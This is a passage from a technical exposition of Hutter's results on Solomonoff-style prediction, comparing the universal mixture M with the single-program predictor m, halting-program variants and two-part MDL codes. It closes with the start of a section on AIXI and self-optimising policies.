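### Computable sequences: the wrong symbols

$m$ satisfies the upper bound in Hutter's theorem because $m(x) \le M(x)$. No positive constant $a$ satisfies the lower bound $m(x) \ge a\,M(x)$ for all strings, but the proof needs this bound only along the actual sequence. If a 500-bit program produces that sequence, $m$ never falls below $2^{-500}$ along it and $M$ never exceeds 1, so the bound holds with $a = 2^{-500}$. The theorem then limits the total value of the wrong symbols to 347 times $2^{500}$.

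A direct argument of Hutter's removes the factor of 347. Consider all the strings that follow the sequence for a while and then end with one wrong symbol. None of them is the beginning of another, so their $M$-values add up to at most 1, and so do their $m$-values. To turn these into predictions, we divide each by $m(x_{<t})$, which is at least $2^{-Km(x_{1:n})}$. This gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{\bar x_t \ne x_t} m(\bar x_t|x_{<t}) \le 2^{Km(x_{1:n})}.$$

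On a computable sequence the sum is finite, so the values of the wrong symbols go to zero. The losses converge too, by the argument that leads from convergence to self-optimisation. However, a wrong symbol might have the value 1, the largest possible error, at each of the first $2^{500}$ steps. Hutter describes such convergence as "of pure academic interest".

A second bound looks much better. Since $m$ is at least $M/Km^2$ up to a constant factor, we can use $1/Km^2$ in place of $a$, and the total is then at most a constant times $Km^3$. For 500 bits, $\ln 2 \cdot Km^3$ is about 87 million, which is large but not hopeless. Hutter says that the bound can be lowered further, to $Km^2 \log Km$. The weakness of this bound is its constant factor, which depends on the universal machine.

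### A machine on which m learns slowly

Hutter constructs a universal machine on which the factor is enormous. The first $s$ bits of the input, for some chosen number $s$, determine what the machine does. If they are all 0, it prints zeros forever. If they are all 1, it runs an ordinary universal machine $U'$ on the rest of the input, so the new machine is also universal. Each of the remaining $2^s - 2$ blocks encodes a number $t$ from 1 to $2^s - 2$ and makes the machine print $t-1$ zeros followed by a 1.

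Let $s = 3$. Input 000 gives zeros for ever, 001 gives 1, 010 gives 01, 011 gives 001, and so on up to 110, which gives 000001. Suppose it never rains, so the record is all zeros. Its shortest program has 3 bits. On each of the first six days, the record so far followed by a 1 for rain also has a 3-bit program. From the second day to the sixth, $m$ therefore gives rain the value $\tfrac18/\tfrac18 = 1$.

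$M$ predicts by counting the programs that agree with the record. Before day 4, for example, the record is 000, and the four inputs 000, 100, 101 and 110 agree with it. Only 100 predicts rain on day 4, so $M$ gives rain a probability of about 1/4. The table leaves out the small contributions from $U'$.

| Day | Inputs that fit the record | Value of rain under $m$ | Value of rain under $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
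| 1 | all | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sum | | 5.1 | 1.6 |

Hutter's general formula for the errors of $m$ is $2^s-2$, which would be 6 here. It counts the first day as a full error too, although $m(\epsilon) = 1$ makes the value of rain on that day only 1/8. The exact sum over these days is $2^s - 3 + 2^{-s}$, but the slip doesn't affect the argument. After day 6, the errors of $m$ add at most 1 in total. The errors of $M$ add up to at most $3\ln 2$, or about 2.1, over all time.

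The damage is small for $s = 3$, but it doubles with each further bit. For $s = 64$, $m$ gives rain the value 1 on about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ dry days, while the errors of $M$ add up to about 44. The constant in front of $Km^3$ must then be at least about $7 \times 10^{13}$. Normalising doesn't help much, since it turns the two values of 1 into two probabilities of 1/2. With Hutter's umbrella table, where the threshold is 1/8, someone who acts on $m$ carries an umbrella and loses 0.1 on each of these days, while an informed person wears sunglasses and loses nothing.

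It is hard to find grounds for dismissing this machine as unreasonable. It runs any program for $U'$ after a prefix of 64 ones, and the theory normally treats a prefix of that length as negligible. This is justified for $M$, because a 64-bit prefix adds at most about 44 to the bound on the total error. The same prefix can add $10^{19}$ for $m$, so a poor choice of machine is much more dangerous there.

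### Noise and the gaps between powers of 1/2

In noisy environments, the predictions of $m$ can fail to converge to the true probabilities at all. Suppose it rains on any given day with probability 3/8, independently of the past. The predictions of $m$ are all powers of 1/2, and the nearest ones to 3/8 are 1/4 and 1/2. So the forecast for rain is off by at least 1/8 every day, on every sequence and for every universal machine. The forecast for a dry day, whose true probability is 5/8, is also off by at least 1/8. The squared errors therefore add up to at least 1/32 a day, so their total is at least 31 after 1000 days and keeps growing.

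Normalising changes the set of possible forecasts without closing the gaps. If the programs for the two extensions differ in length by $z$ bits, the normalised forecast is $1/(1+2^z)$ for some whole number $z$, which gives

$$\ldots,\ \tfrac19,\ \tfrac15,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac23,\ \tfrac45,\ \tfrac89,\ \ldots$$

If a coin lands 1 with probability 5/12, that probability is halfway between 1/3 and 1/2, so the normalised forecast always misses it by at least 1/12. Hutter extends both results to larger alphabets. For instance, if three kinds of weather are equally likely, the raw values can't match the true probability of 1/3.

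This is consistent with the convergence theorem because the values of $m$ can add up to more than 1. $m$ dominates the 3/8 coin and its forecasts obey the chain rule, so the total relative entropy stays bounded. On any day when the values add up to at most 1, the relative entropy is at least the sum of the squared errors, which is at least 1/32. The total therefore stays bounded only if other days contribute negative amounts, which requires values that add up to more than 1. If $m$ gives both kinds of weather 1/2, the day adds 0.032. If it gives rain 1/2 and a dry day 1, the day adds −0.40, which offsets about thirteen days of the first kind. These negative amounts keep the log loss of $m$ low even if its forecasts never improve.

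This is also how $m$ can stay within a constant factor of $M$ along a random sequence and still predict badly.

### Does the shortest code point to the likeliest continuation?

Vitányi and Li reach a more favourable conclusion. They show that if $xy$ begins a sequence that is random for a computable $\mu$, then $-\log_2 \mu(y|x)$ and $Km(xy) - Km(x)$ differ by at most a constant. They infer that, with probability tending to 1, the most probable continuation of a given length is the one that adds the fewest bits to the shortest program.

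Hutter accepts the theorem but rejects the inference. If it rains with probability 0.6, the ideal code lengths for rain and a dry day differ by $\log_2(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.58 bits. Program lengths are whole numbers, so they can't differ by that amount, and a constant error of one bit is enough to reverse the order. The theorem also covers only continuations that actually occur, while choosing between continuations requires good values for the others too.

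Vitányi and Li recommend fairly long continuations, so that the constant matters less. This doesn't seem to help when the days are independent. The most probable weather for the next 100 days is rain on all of them, and replacing one wet day with a dry one again adds only 0.58 bits to the code length. This difference is the same for a continuation of any length.

### Losses on every machine

Bad forecasts need not lead to bad decisions, so Hutter also looks for losses under which predicting with $m$ leads to the wrong action. With three actions, the gap between 1/3 and 1/2 makes such losses easy to find. When the chance of rain is 2/5 and the raincoat's loss is 3/8, the raincoat from the earlier example is the best choice, but a user of $m$ never takes it and so loses 16/15 times as much as necessary. If the raincoat's loss is only slightly more than 1/3, the user still never takes it, and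 the ratio rises to almost 6/5. This holds on every day, on every sequence and for every universal machine.

With two actions, a forecast on the correct side of the threshold is enough to pick the right action, so the argument is less direct. Let the chance of rain be $\sqrt2 - 1$, or about 0.414. The nearest possible forecasts are again 1/3 and 1/2, so on each day $m$ is either too low or too high. Every sequence has infinitely many low forecasts or infinitely many high ones, so at least one of these two events has probability 1/2 or more. If it is the event with infinitely many low forecasts, we choose losses with a threshold just above 1/3. Otherwise we choose a threshold just below 1/2. In both cases, with probability at least 1/2, the user of $m$ takes the wrong action infinitely often and on those days loses about $\sqrt2$ times the optimum.

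The proof works for every machine, but it doesn't show which of the two loss functions causes the failure on a given machine, and it guarantees a failure only with probability 1/2.

### A machine that turns a fair coin into a biased one

On a specially chosen machine, $m$ fails with high probability even on a fair coin, whose probability of 1/2 it is able to express. Hutter's example is a machine that copies its input to its output, but holds back what it has read until a 0 arrives. The input must begin with a 1, which only selects this mode. To print a string $x$ followed by 0, the machine needs the initial 1, then $x$, then 0, which makes $\ell(x)+2$ bits. To print $x$ followed by 1, it needs the initial 1, then $x$, then 1, and then another 0 to release the output, which makes $\ell(x)+3$ bits. (The paper gives both lengths as one bit shorter, but only the difference matters.)

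So a 0 always looks one bit cheaper than a 1. After normalising, $m$ gives a dry day 2/3 and rain 1/3, whatever has happened before. Now let a fair coin decide the weather, and let someone choose between two actions:

| Action | Loss if dry | Loss if rainy | Expected loss according to $m$ | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Full rain gear | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 1/3 |

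The user of $m$ goes out unprotected every day and loses an average of 1/2 per day. Someone who knows that the coin is fair wears the rain gear and loses 1/3 per day, so the user's loss is 3/2 times the optimal loss. Over 1000 days, the user loses 500 on average instead of 333.

This machine is not yet universal, so Hutter has it run an ordinary universal machine $U'$ on the rest of any input that begins with $s+1$ zeros. To supply shorter programs and repair the forecasts, $U'$ would have to compress the record by about $s$ bits to make up for the prefix. Short programs are so few that only a fraction of about $2^{-s}$ of all records can be compressed that much, which is about one in a million for $s = 20$. By an argument like the one about the gambler at fair odds, the user of $m$ will, with high probability, keep losing too much forever.

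When the data are noisy, the shortest program has to include the random data verbatim, and its prediction of the next symbol depends on an arbitrary detail of how the machine ends such a program. $M$ avoids this problem because it counts all the longer programs as well as those that end in a 0. On this machine, many programs output $x$ followed by a 1, and they differ in how many further symbols they read before the next 0. Their weights of $2^{-\ell(x)-3}$, $2^{-\ell(x)-4}$ and so on add up to $2^{-\ell(x)-2}$, which is the weight of the single program that outputs $x$ followed by a 0.

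### Any loss function, on a machine to match

Changing the loss function does not generally solve this problem. Hutter shows that, for a suitable machine and environment, $m$ fails with high probability under any loss function that isn't degenerate. A loss function is degenerate if a single action is best whatever happens, so that forecasts don't matter.

The binary version in Hutter's conference paper shows how wrong $m$ can be. It groups days into periods of four, and each period follows one of eight equally likely patterns. One pattern is four dry days. The other seven start with a wet day and continue with any three days that aren't all dry. So the first day of each period is wet with probability 7/8.

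The machine reads an initial 1 and then one block of three bits for each period. The block 000 stands for four dry days, and every other block stands for a wet day followed by the weather the block encodes. Again the machine holds back its output, this time until it reads a block 000. Suppose the completed periods take $L$ bits. If the next day is dry, the shortest program consists of the initial 1, the $L$ bits and 000, for a total of $L+4$ bits. If the next day is wet, the program needs one more block before the 000 that releases the output, for a total of $L+7$ bits. The difference of 3 bits is a factor of 8, so the normalised forecast for rain is 1/9, while the true probability is 7/8.

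In Hutter's umbrella table, the threshold for taking the umbrella is a 1/8 probability of rain. The forecast of 1/9 is below it, so the user of $m$ wears sunglasses on the first day of every period. The expected loss on that day is 0.875, compared with 0.275 for the umbrella. As the blocks get longer, the forecast tends to 0 while the true probability tends to 1, so for every non-degenerate loss function some block length leads to the wrong action. As before, the machine becomes universal by running $U'$ after a different prefix. If that prefix is long enough, then with high probability $U'$ does not interfere.

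### Which failures depend on the machine

| Failure of $m$ | Universal machines |
|---|---|
| Additivity fails at almost every step of a computable sequence | all |
| Raw forecasts never match the 3/8 coin, and normalised ones never match the 5/12 coin | all |
| With three or more actions, some losses stay above the optimum every day | all |
| With two actions, some losses exceed the optimum infinitely often, with probability at least 1/2 | all, but the loss function may depend on the machine |
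| The values of wrong symbols add up to about $2^s$ on a sequence with an $s$-bit program | specially built ones |
| Decisions fail with high probability for any given non-degenerate loss function | specially built ones |

The last two rows leave some room to defend $m$. For some universal machines, the constant in front of $Km^3$ may have a reasonable size. Hutter regards whether such machines exist as probably the most interesting open question about $m$, and expects that, if they do, they would be natural in other ways too. It is also unknown whether the bound can be reduced to a multiple of $Km$, which would make $m$ comparable to $M$ for deterministic sequences.

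Nobody has ruled out a universal machine on which $m$ is self-optimising for some non-degenerate loss function. But properties in this field typically hold either for all universal machines or for none, so Hutter expects $m$ to fail on all of them. Even if $m$ led to good decisions on some machine, that would not fix its forecasts, because they are limited to powers of 1/2 on every machine.

One could instead describe the noise separately with a two-part code, which first describes a probability model and then uses that model to describe the data. The model can use any computable probability, including 3/8. Poland and Hutter (2018) prove in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* that predictions from such codes also converge under noise, though their error bound is exponential in the complexity of the environment. However, the length of the model has to count in full. Li,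 Teng and colleagues (2026) show in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* that if it counts for less, a model that memorises the record can score almost as well as the best one. A predictor that accepts nearly optimal models may then forecast a fair coin with certainty every day. They compare this form of overfitting to the failure of $m$.

Hutter doesn't claim that $m$ fails on the sequences people meet in practice. A forecaster often knows more about the environment than that it is computable, and a modest extra assumption about the environment or the losses might be enough to prove that $m$ does well. Which assumptions would suffice is also an open question. The only example Hutter gives is the class of computable sequences, which is small, and even there convergence can be slow.

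## Assessing other predictors based on description length

The predictor $m$ is one way to turn program lengths into predictions. Hutter also considered using only programs that halt, giving the machine the sequence's length, and predicting whatever the shortest program outputs next. Unlike these alternatives, a two-part code works on noisy data, but it may learn very slowly.

### Programs that halt

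The value $k(x) = 2^{-K(x)}$ comes from the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts. For a string of length $n$, $K(x)$ exceeds $KM(x)$ by at most about $K(n)$, which is 20 to 30 bits for a typical length near a million. (Hutter's theorem gives the gap as at most $2\log_2 K(x)$, but long runs of zeros violate this.)

Despite this closeness, $k$ is unsuitable for prediction. Up to a constant factor, $k(x)$ is the probability that a random program prints exactly $x$ and halts. A program that halts after printing $xa$ has not printed exactly $x$, so $k(xa)/k(x)$ compares two mutually exclusive outcomes and isn't a conditional probability.

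In a desert where it never rains, the record after $n$ days is $n$ zeros, and $k$ gives it a value of about $2^{-K(n)}$. This tends to 0 as $n$ grows, while the environment gives the record probability 1, so $k$ doesn't dominate even this environment. The value can also rise as the record gets longer. Most numbers just below $2^{1000}$ take about 1000 bits to describe, but $2^{1000}$ itself takes only about 20, so the value rises by a factor of about $2^{980}$ between a typical day in that range and day $2^{1000}$. Therefore $k$ isn't monotone, and so it isn't a semimeasure.

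The forecasts fail on every universal machine. As Hutter notes, a single symbol always has a short description. Some fixed instruction of $d$ bits turns any program for $x0$ into a program for $x1$, so $K(x1) \le K(x0) + d$. After normalising, $k$ gives rain a probability of at least $1/(1+2^d)$, whatever the past weather. If $d$ is 10, that is about one in a thousand even after a billion dry years, so someone who finds an umbrella a small enough nuisance would always carry one.

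A badly chosen machine makes this much worse. Hutter takes a universal machine $U'$ for halting programs and builds another one, $U$. On input $1p$, $U$ prints what $U'$ prints on $p$ and adds a 1. On input $00p$, it adds a 0 instead. If the shortest program for $x$ on $U'$ has 10 bits, the shortest programs on $U$ have 11 bits for $x1$ and 12 for $x0$. With 1 standing for rain, the normalised forecast for rain is therefore 2/3 after every record, so someone who guesses the likelier symbol always guesses rain and is always wrong in a desert where it never rains. Hutter left open whether every universal machine has a computable sequence on which guessing with $k$ is wrong infinitely often.

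### Telling the machine the length

The gap between $K$ and $KM$ arises because a halting program has to determine where the string ends. We could give the machine this information without counting it towards the program's length. Let $K(x|n)$ be the length of the shortest halting program that prints $x$ when the machine can read the length $n$ of $x$.

The function $2^{-K(x|n)}$ is at least a fixed multiple of $M(x)$. This is because the $M$-values of all strings of length $n$ add up to at most 1, so a program given $n$ can assign each of these strings a codeword of about $-\log_2 M(x)$ bits. The function therefore dominates everything that $M$ dominates. It is also lower semicomputable, and its ratios obey the chain rule.

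The function still predicts badly. The records $x0$ and $x1$ have the same length, and a short instruction again turns a program for one into a program for the other. The wrong symbol therefore always receives at least a fixed share of the probability, and we can decide which symbol receives more by choosing the machine.

It is not additive. None of the strings 1, 01, 001, 0001 and so on is the beginning of another, so a semimeasure gives them a total of at most 1. But one short program can print any of them given its length, so each gets at least some fixed positive value and the total is infinite. It is not monotonic either. Suppose we add zeros to 30 random bits until the length of the string is the number whose binary digits are a 1 followed by those 30 bits. The length now contains all the information in the string, so a program of a few bits can print more than a billion symbols, while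 printing the first 30 alone takes about 30 bits.

Among $M$, $m$ and $k$, the larger function is always the better predictor. According to Hutter, larger is better for semimeasures in general, because a larger semimeasure dominates more environments, but this doesn't hold for other functions. For example, $2^{-K(x|n)}$ is not a semimeasure. Its values add up to at most 1 at each length, but nothing connects the values at one length with those at the next. In a semimeasure, the values of a string's one-symbol extensions add up to at most the value of the string, so a high value for one extension leaves less for the others.

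### Running the shortest program onward

A simpler method is to take the shortest program that prints the record, let it keep running, and predict the next symbol it prints. The predicted symbol gets the value 1 and all others get 0. As long as the chosen programs keep printing, these values define a proper measure, and they obey the chain rule by construction.

This measure puts all its probability on the one sequence it predicts from the start. If that sequence begins with a dry day, the measure assigns the value 0 to the first day of an environment in which it always rains, so dominance fails. The forecasts recover better than this suggests, because after a wrong prediction they come from the shortest program for the new record.

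Hutter didn't check whether the forecasts converge on computable sequences, but a counting argument shows that they do. Suppose the sequence has a program of $L$ bits. The predictor never uses a longer program, and each mistake rules out the program that made it. There are fewer than $2^{L+1}$ programs of at most $L$ bits, so the predictor makes fewer than $2^{L+1}$ mistakes. This bound is too large to be useful in practice when $L = 500$. On the machine where $m$ gave rain the value 1 for $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ dry days, this predictor can be wrong on as many days if it breaks ties between equally short programs badly.

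It fails completely under noise because its forecasts are always 0 or 1. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather, and change the earlier example so that the raincoat's loss is 0.01 in any weather. The raincoat is now by far the best choice. But a user who is certain of dry weather goes out unprotected, and one who is certain of rain wears the full rain gear, because each expects a loss of 0. Their true expected losses are 1/2 and 1/3.

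### Two-part codes

Take a list of hypotheses, each a measure or semimeasure $\nu$ with a weight $w(\nu)$, where the weights add up to at most 1. In a two-part code, the hypothesis takes $-\log_2 w(\nu)$ bits and the data take $-\log_2 \nu(x)$ bits. Choosing the hypothesis with the smallest total is the same as finding

$$\varrho(x) = \max_\nu\, w(\nu)\,\nu(x).$$

This is the largest term in the mixture of these hypotheses, just as $m$ is the largest term in the sum for $M$.

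Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, distinguish two main ways to predict with minimum description length (MDL). The static predictor finds the best hypothesis for the record $x$ and uses that hypothesis's forecast. The dynamic predictor finds the best hypothesis for each possible continuation $xa$ and takes the ratio $\varrho(xa)/\varrho(x)$.

The static and dynamic forecasts differ for the three coins from the discussion of dominance. After 1101, the fair coin takes 1 bit for the hypothesis and 4 for the data, while the 3/4 coin takes 2 and 3.2. The fair coin's total is 0.2 bits shorter, so the static forecast for a 1 is 1/2. For the dynamic forecast, we also need the best descriptions of 11011 and 11010. The 3/4 coin describes 11011 best and the fair coin describes 11010 best, which gives values of 0.63 for a 1 and 0.50 for a 0. After normalising,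 the dynamic forecast for a 1 is 0.56, compared with the mixture's 0.60.

Much of machine learning is roughly static prediction. Someone who fits a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predicts with that network alone is searching for the best two-part description within a class. Dynamic prediction is rarer because it takes more computation.

A third variant works like dynamic prediction but leaves the weights out of the ratio, and this omission matters. In an example from Poland and Hutter, two hypotheses remain tied for ever and both forecast 1/2. If the choice alternates between them, the unweighted ratio moves back and forth between 1/4 and 1.

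### Why these predictions converge and those of m don't

In the coin example, the dynamic values added up to 1.13, so $\varrho$ isn't a semimeasure and Solomonoff's theorem doesn't apply. But Poland and Hutter prove that both the static and dynamic forecasts converge in mean sum whenever the true environment $\mu$ is a measure on the list.

Suppose first that all hypotheses are measures. The values that the best hypothesis for $x$ assigns to the one-symbol extensions of $x$ sum to its value for $x$, and switching to another hypothesis can only raise an extension's value. So the total value of the extensions is never less than the value of $x$, and it is greater only when the best hypothesis changes.

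Now add up $\varrho$ over all strings of length $n$. As $n$ grows, this total never falls. It also never exceeds 1, because $\varrho$ is at most the mixture. All the excesses, over all strings of all lengths, therefore add up to at most 1. Since $\mu(x) \le \varrho(x)/w(\mu)$, the relative excess on data from $\mu$ adds up to at most $1/w(\mu)$ on average. For the normalised dynamic forecasts, the total relative entropy is the usual dominance term plus the cost of the excess, so the expected squared errors satisfy

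$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_a \big(\varrho_{\text{norm}}(a|x_{<t})-\mu(a|x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)} + \frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

If the list includes semimeasures, a string's extensions may have less total mass than the string itself. But the shortfall is at most the mass that the mixture loses at that string, and these losses also add up to at most 1, so the bound stays the same.

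For $m$, the total over all strings of length $n$ never exceeds 1 either. But when both extensions of a string need longer programs, their values can add up to less than that of the string, and nothing limits these shortfalls. Each shortfall allows a later excess without pushing the total above 1, so under noise $m$ can keep violating additivity forever. Convergence thus doesn't strictly require the semimeasure property, only that the violations have a small enough total.

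The chosen hypothesis needn't be the true one, even in the long run. Suppose the true hypothesis, that it never rains, has weight 1/8, and a rival with weight 7/8 gives rain a probability of $2^{-t}$ on day $t$. The rival gives the endless dry record a probability of about 0.29, so its score never falls below twice that of the true hypothesis. It is therefore always chosen, though its forecasts converge to the truth.

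### A much larger bound

For a mixture, the bound on the total squared error is $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. The following table compares this with Poland and Hutter's bounds for a 20-bit hypothesis, whose weight is $2^{-20}$.

| Predictor | Bound | 20-bit hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | $\ln(1/w)$ | 13.9 |
| Dynamic, normalised | $1/w + \ln(1/w)$ | 1,048,590 |
| Dynamic, raw values | $8/w$ | 8.4 million |
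| Static, raw values | $21/w$ | 22 million |
| Static, normalised | $32/w$ | 33.6 million |

For the mixture, the expected number of days on which a forecast is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 1,390, or under four years. For the normalised dynamic predictor, the bound is 105 million days, or about 287,000 years. Its bound on losses is just as weak. When the informed person has lost 1000, which takes about 7,000 days in the umbrella example, the bound on the excess loss is 4.3 million, far more than anyone could lose in that time. The bound still implies that the average excess loss per day tends to zero.

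A better proof couldn't remove the factor $1/w(\mu)$ in general. Suppose it never rains, and the list contains the true hypothesis and $2^{20}-1$ others, each of which predicts dry weather until a different day and rain from then on. All have the same weight. Each day, one remaining hypothesis predicts that the rain starts that day, and it has the same score as the true hypothesis. The dynamic predictor uses only the best score for each continuation, so it gives rain a probability of 1/2 every day for about 2,870 years, and its squared errors add up to about 524,000. The mixture takes into account how many hypotheses predict each outcome, and its total is about 1.3.

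The assessment also depends on how error is measured. Let a fair coin generate the data, and let the list contain that coin and a coin that always lands 0, with equal weights. If the first toss is a 0, the static predictor chooses the second coin and rules out a 1. Its expected relative entropy is therefore infinite, although its expected squared errors add up to only about 1/2. Li and Teng also use squared error as their main criterion.

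### When the smaller bound returns

Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, show that the large bound can arise even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed chance of heads, so it does not come only from contrived hypotheses about the distant future. In their example, the true coin is fair, the others land heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on towards 1/2, and all $2^{20}$ coins have 20-bit codes. The squared errors of the forecast for heads then add up to at least 12,483.

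The errors with coins are far less serious than those in the desert. For a 20-bit hypothesis, the expected squared error after $n$ tosses is at most about $20/n$, or 0.002 after 10,000 tosses. Even if the error always equalled $20/n$, the total would take more than $10^{270}$ tosses to reach 12,483. Poland and Hutter conclude that the total error may be the wrong way to judge the speed of convergence. That seems right here, since these errors are too small to notice, whereas a forecast of 1/2 in a desert is useless from the first day.

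For coins, whether the total error is small depends mainly on the false hypotheses close to the truth. If every hypothesis within $2^{-k}$ of the true chance has a code of at least about $k$ bits, the total error is at most a constant times the code length of the truth. This condition holds, for example, when the possible chances are finite binary fractions and each code is at least as long as the fraction. It fails in the bad example, where one coin lies within $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ of the truth but has a 20-bit code. The constant in the proof is huge, but in simulations the total stayed below half the code length, or 10 for a 20-bit fraction. The mixture's bound for the same forecast is 7. The total is also small when the list of coins is short, because for $N$ coins it is at most a constant times $N$ plus the code length.

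Poland and Hutter don't know whether the smaller bound holds when the code lengths come from a universal machine. But they construct a universal machine that gives short codes to coins whose probability of heads is very close to 1/2, and with this machine the total error is exponentially large. As with $m$, a prefix that is harmless for the mixture can make a predictor that relies on a single hypothesis perform very badly.

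Independent examples without noise also remove the exponential factor. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) includes the standard proof for a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with all its examples. A rule that is wrong on a fraction $e$ of cases fits all $n$ examples with probability at most $e^{-en}$. Since there are few short rules, with probability 99% every 20-bit rule that fits the examples has an error rate of at most $(20\ln 2 + \ln 100)/n$. For 10,000 examples, this is below 0.2%. The argument doesn't apply to the desert example, because the false hypotheses there make all their mistakes in the future and past data can't rule them out.

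Convergence also depends on finding the best description exactly, which people rarely do in practice. The overfitting that Li and colleagues describe can persist for ever if the total code length only has to be within a fixed percentage of the minimum. A million tosses of a fair coin take about a million bits to describe, so a tolerance of 1% allows about 10,000 extra bits. The hypothesis that all past tosses were fair but the next is certain to be heads needs only a few dozen bits more than the fair-coin hypothesis. Exact minimisation would reject it, but it is well within the tolerance, and a similar hypothesis is available after every further toss.

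The true environment must also be on the list. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025) constructs classification problems in which this assumption fails. The list contains one good rule and infinitely many worse ones, and as the data grow, some worse rule almost always fits the sample well enough to be chosen over the good one. This happens for any fixed positive weight on rule length, so penalising complexity more heavily doesn't fully solve the problem.

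### The candidates compared

If the list contains all lower semicomputable semimeasures, the universal mixture is one of the hypotheses, so $\varrho$ is within a constant factor of $M$. If the list contains only computable measures, $\varrho$ is at most a constant times $m$, because a program can decode the two-part description. In this second case, $\varrho$ still converges under noise, where $m$ can fail to converge.

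In the table, dominance and convergence refer to the computable measures. The two-part predictor is the dynamic one, and its list contains all lower semicomputable semimeasures.

| Property | $M$ | Normalised $M$ | $m$ | $k$ | Length given | Shortest program continued | Two-part code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | yes | on typical data | nearly | up to a factor of about $2^{K(n)}$ | up to a factor of about $2^{K(n)}$ | no | yes |
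| Dominance | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Semimeasure | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Chain rule | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lower semicomputability | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Convergence | fast | fast | computable sequences only | no | no | computable sequences only | yes, but can be slow |
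| Self-optimisation | fast | fast | computable sequences only | no | no | computable sequences only | yes, but can be slow |

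## Agents whose actions change what they observe

Most decisions affect what the person making them later observes. Someone who takes a new job learns what that job is like, but not how the old one would have gone, and may be unable to go back. By contrast, carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, and someone who leaves it at home still finds out whether it rained. Convergent predictions no longer guarantee good decisions when the probabilities of an agent's future observations depend on its actions and it gets data only about the actions it takes.

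### The agent and its value

At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $y_t$, and the environment returns a percept $x_t$, consisting of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action from the history so far. An environment $\nu$ assigns probability $\nu(x_{1:n} \,\|\, y_{1:n})$ to the percepts $x_{1:n}$ when the agent takes the actions $y_{1:n}$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which $\nu$ assigns no probability. A percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

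The value of a policy $\pi$ in $\nu$ is its expected reward. We can take the average over a fixed lifespan of $m$ steps, or we can give the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$, where the weights have a finite sum. From step $t$ on, with a history $h$, the discounted value is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^\infty \gamma_k r_k\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^\infty \gamma_k.$$

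Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry most of the weight. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma_k = 0.99^k$, half the weight always lies on the next 69 steps. With $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$, half the weight lies on roughly the next $k$ steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

An agent that knows the environment can find its best action by working backwards from the end of its lifespan, averaging over percepts and maximising over actions. An agent that doesn't know the environment can do the same with a mixture,

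$$\xi(x_{1:n} \,\|\, y_{1:n}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x_{1:n} \,\|\, y_{1:n}).$$

AIXI is the agent that maximises value under this mixture when the class contains all lower semicomputable environments, with weights such as $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The mixture dominates every environment in the class for every sequence of actions, with constant $w_\nu$. So for any fixed policy, the proof that predictions converge still applies to the percepts it leads to.

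### Hutter's theorem of 2002

A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, its average value approaches the best achievable as the lifespan grows. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) gives the main positive result, which is that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, then the policy that is optimal for the mixture is too.

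The proof is short. Let $V_\nu^*$ be the best achievable average value in $\nu$, let $\pi$ be a self-optimising policy, and let $\pi_\xi$ be the mixture-optimal one. A policy's value under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, and $\pi_\xi$ maximises this average. Hence

$$w_\mu\big(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_\xi}\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi}\big).$$

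Every shortfall on the right goes to zero and none exceeds 1, so their weighted sum goes to zero. Dividing by $w_\mu$ finishes the proof.

Dividing by $w_\mu$ makes the bound much weaker than the prediction bounds for mixtures, which contain $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ instead of $1/w_\mu$. The bounds for two-part codes also contain $1/w_\mu$. Suppose $\pi$ falls short of the optimum by at most 0.001 per step in every environment. For a 20-bit environment, with $w_\mu = 2^{-20}$, the theorem then limits the shortfall of $\pi_\xi$ only to 1,049 per step, which is useless when rewards never exceed 1. To guarantee a shortfall below 0.1, $\pi$ would have to come within about one ten-millionth of the optimum.

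This version of the theorem uses a different policy for each lifespan. Hutter also proves a discounted version for a single agent that runs forever. This version replaces the weights with posterior weights, so the proof requires the posterior weight of the true environment to stay above some positive number. This holds with probability 1 because the ratio of $\xi$ to $\mu$ is again the fortune of a gambler at fair odds, which converges to a finite limit.

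### Environments that forgive mistakes

The theorem is useful only for classes that have a self-optimising policy. Hutter's example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the current percept and the action, so we can call the percepts states. The process is ergodic, in Hutter's sense, if some policy visits every state infinitely often. An agent in such an environment can always return to a state it has left.

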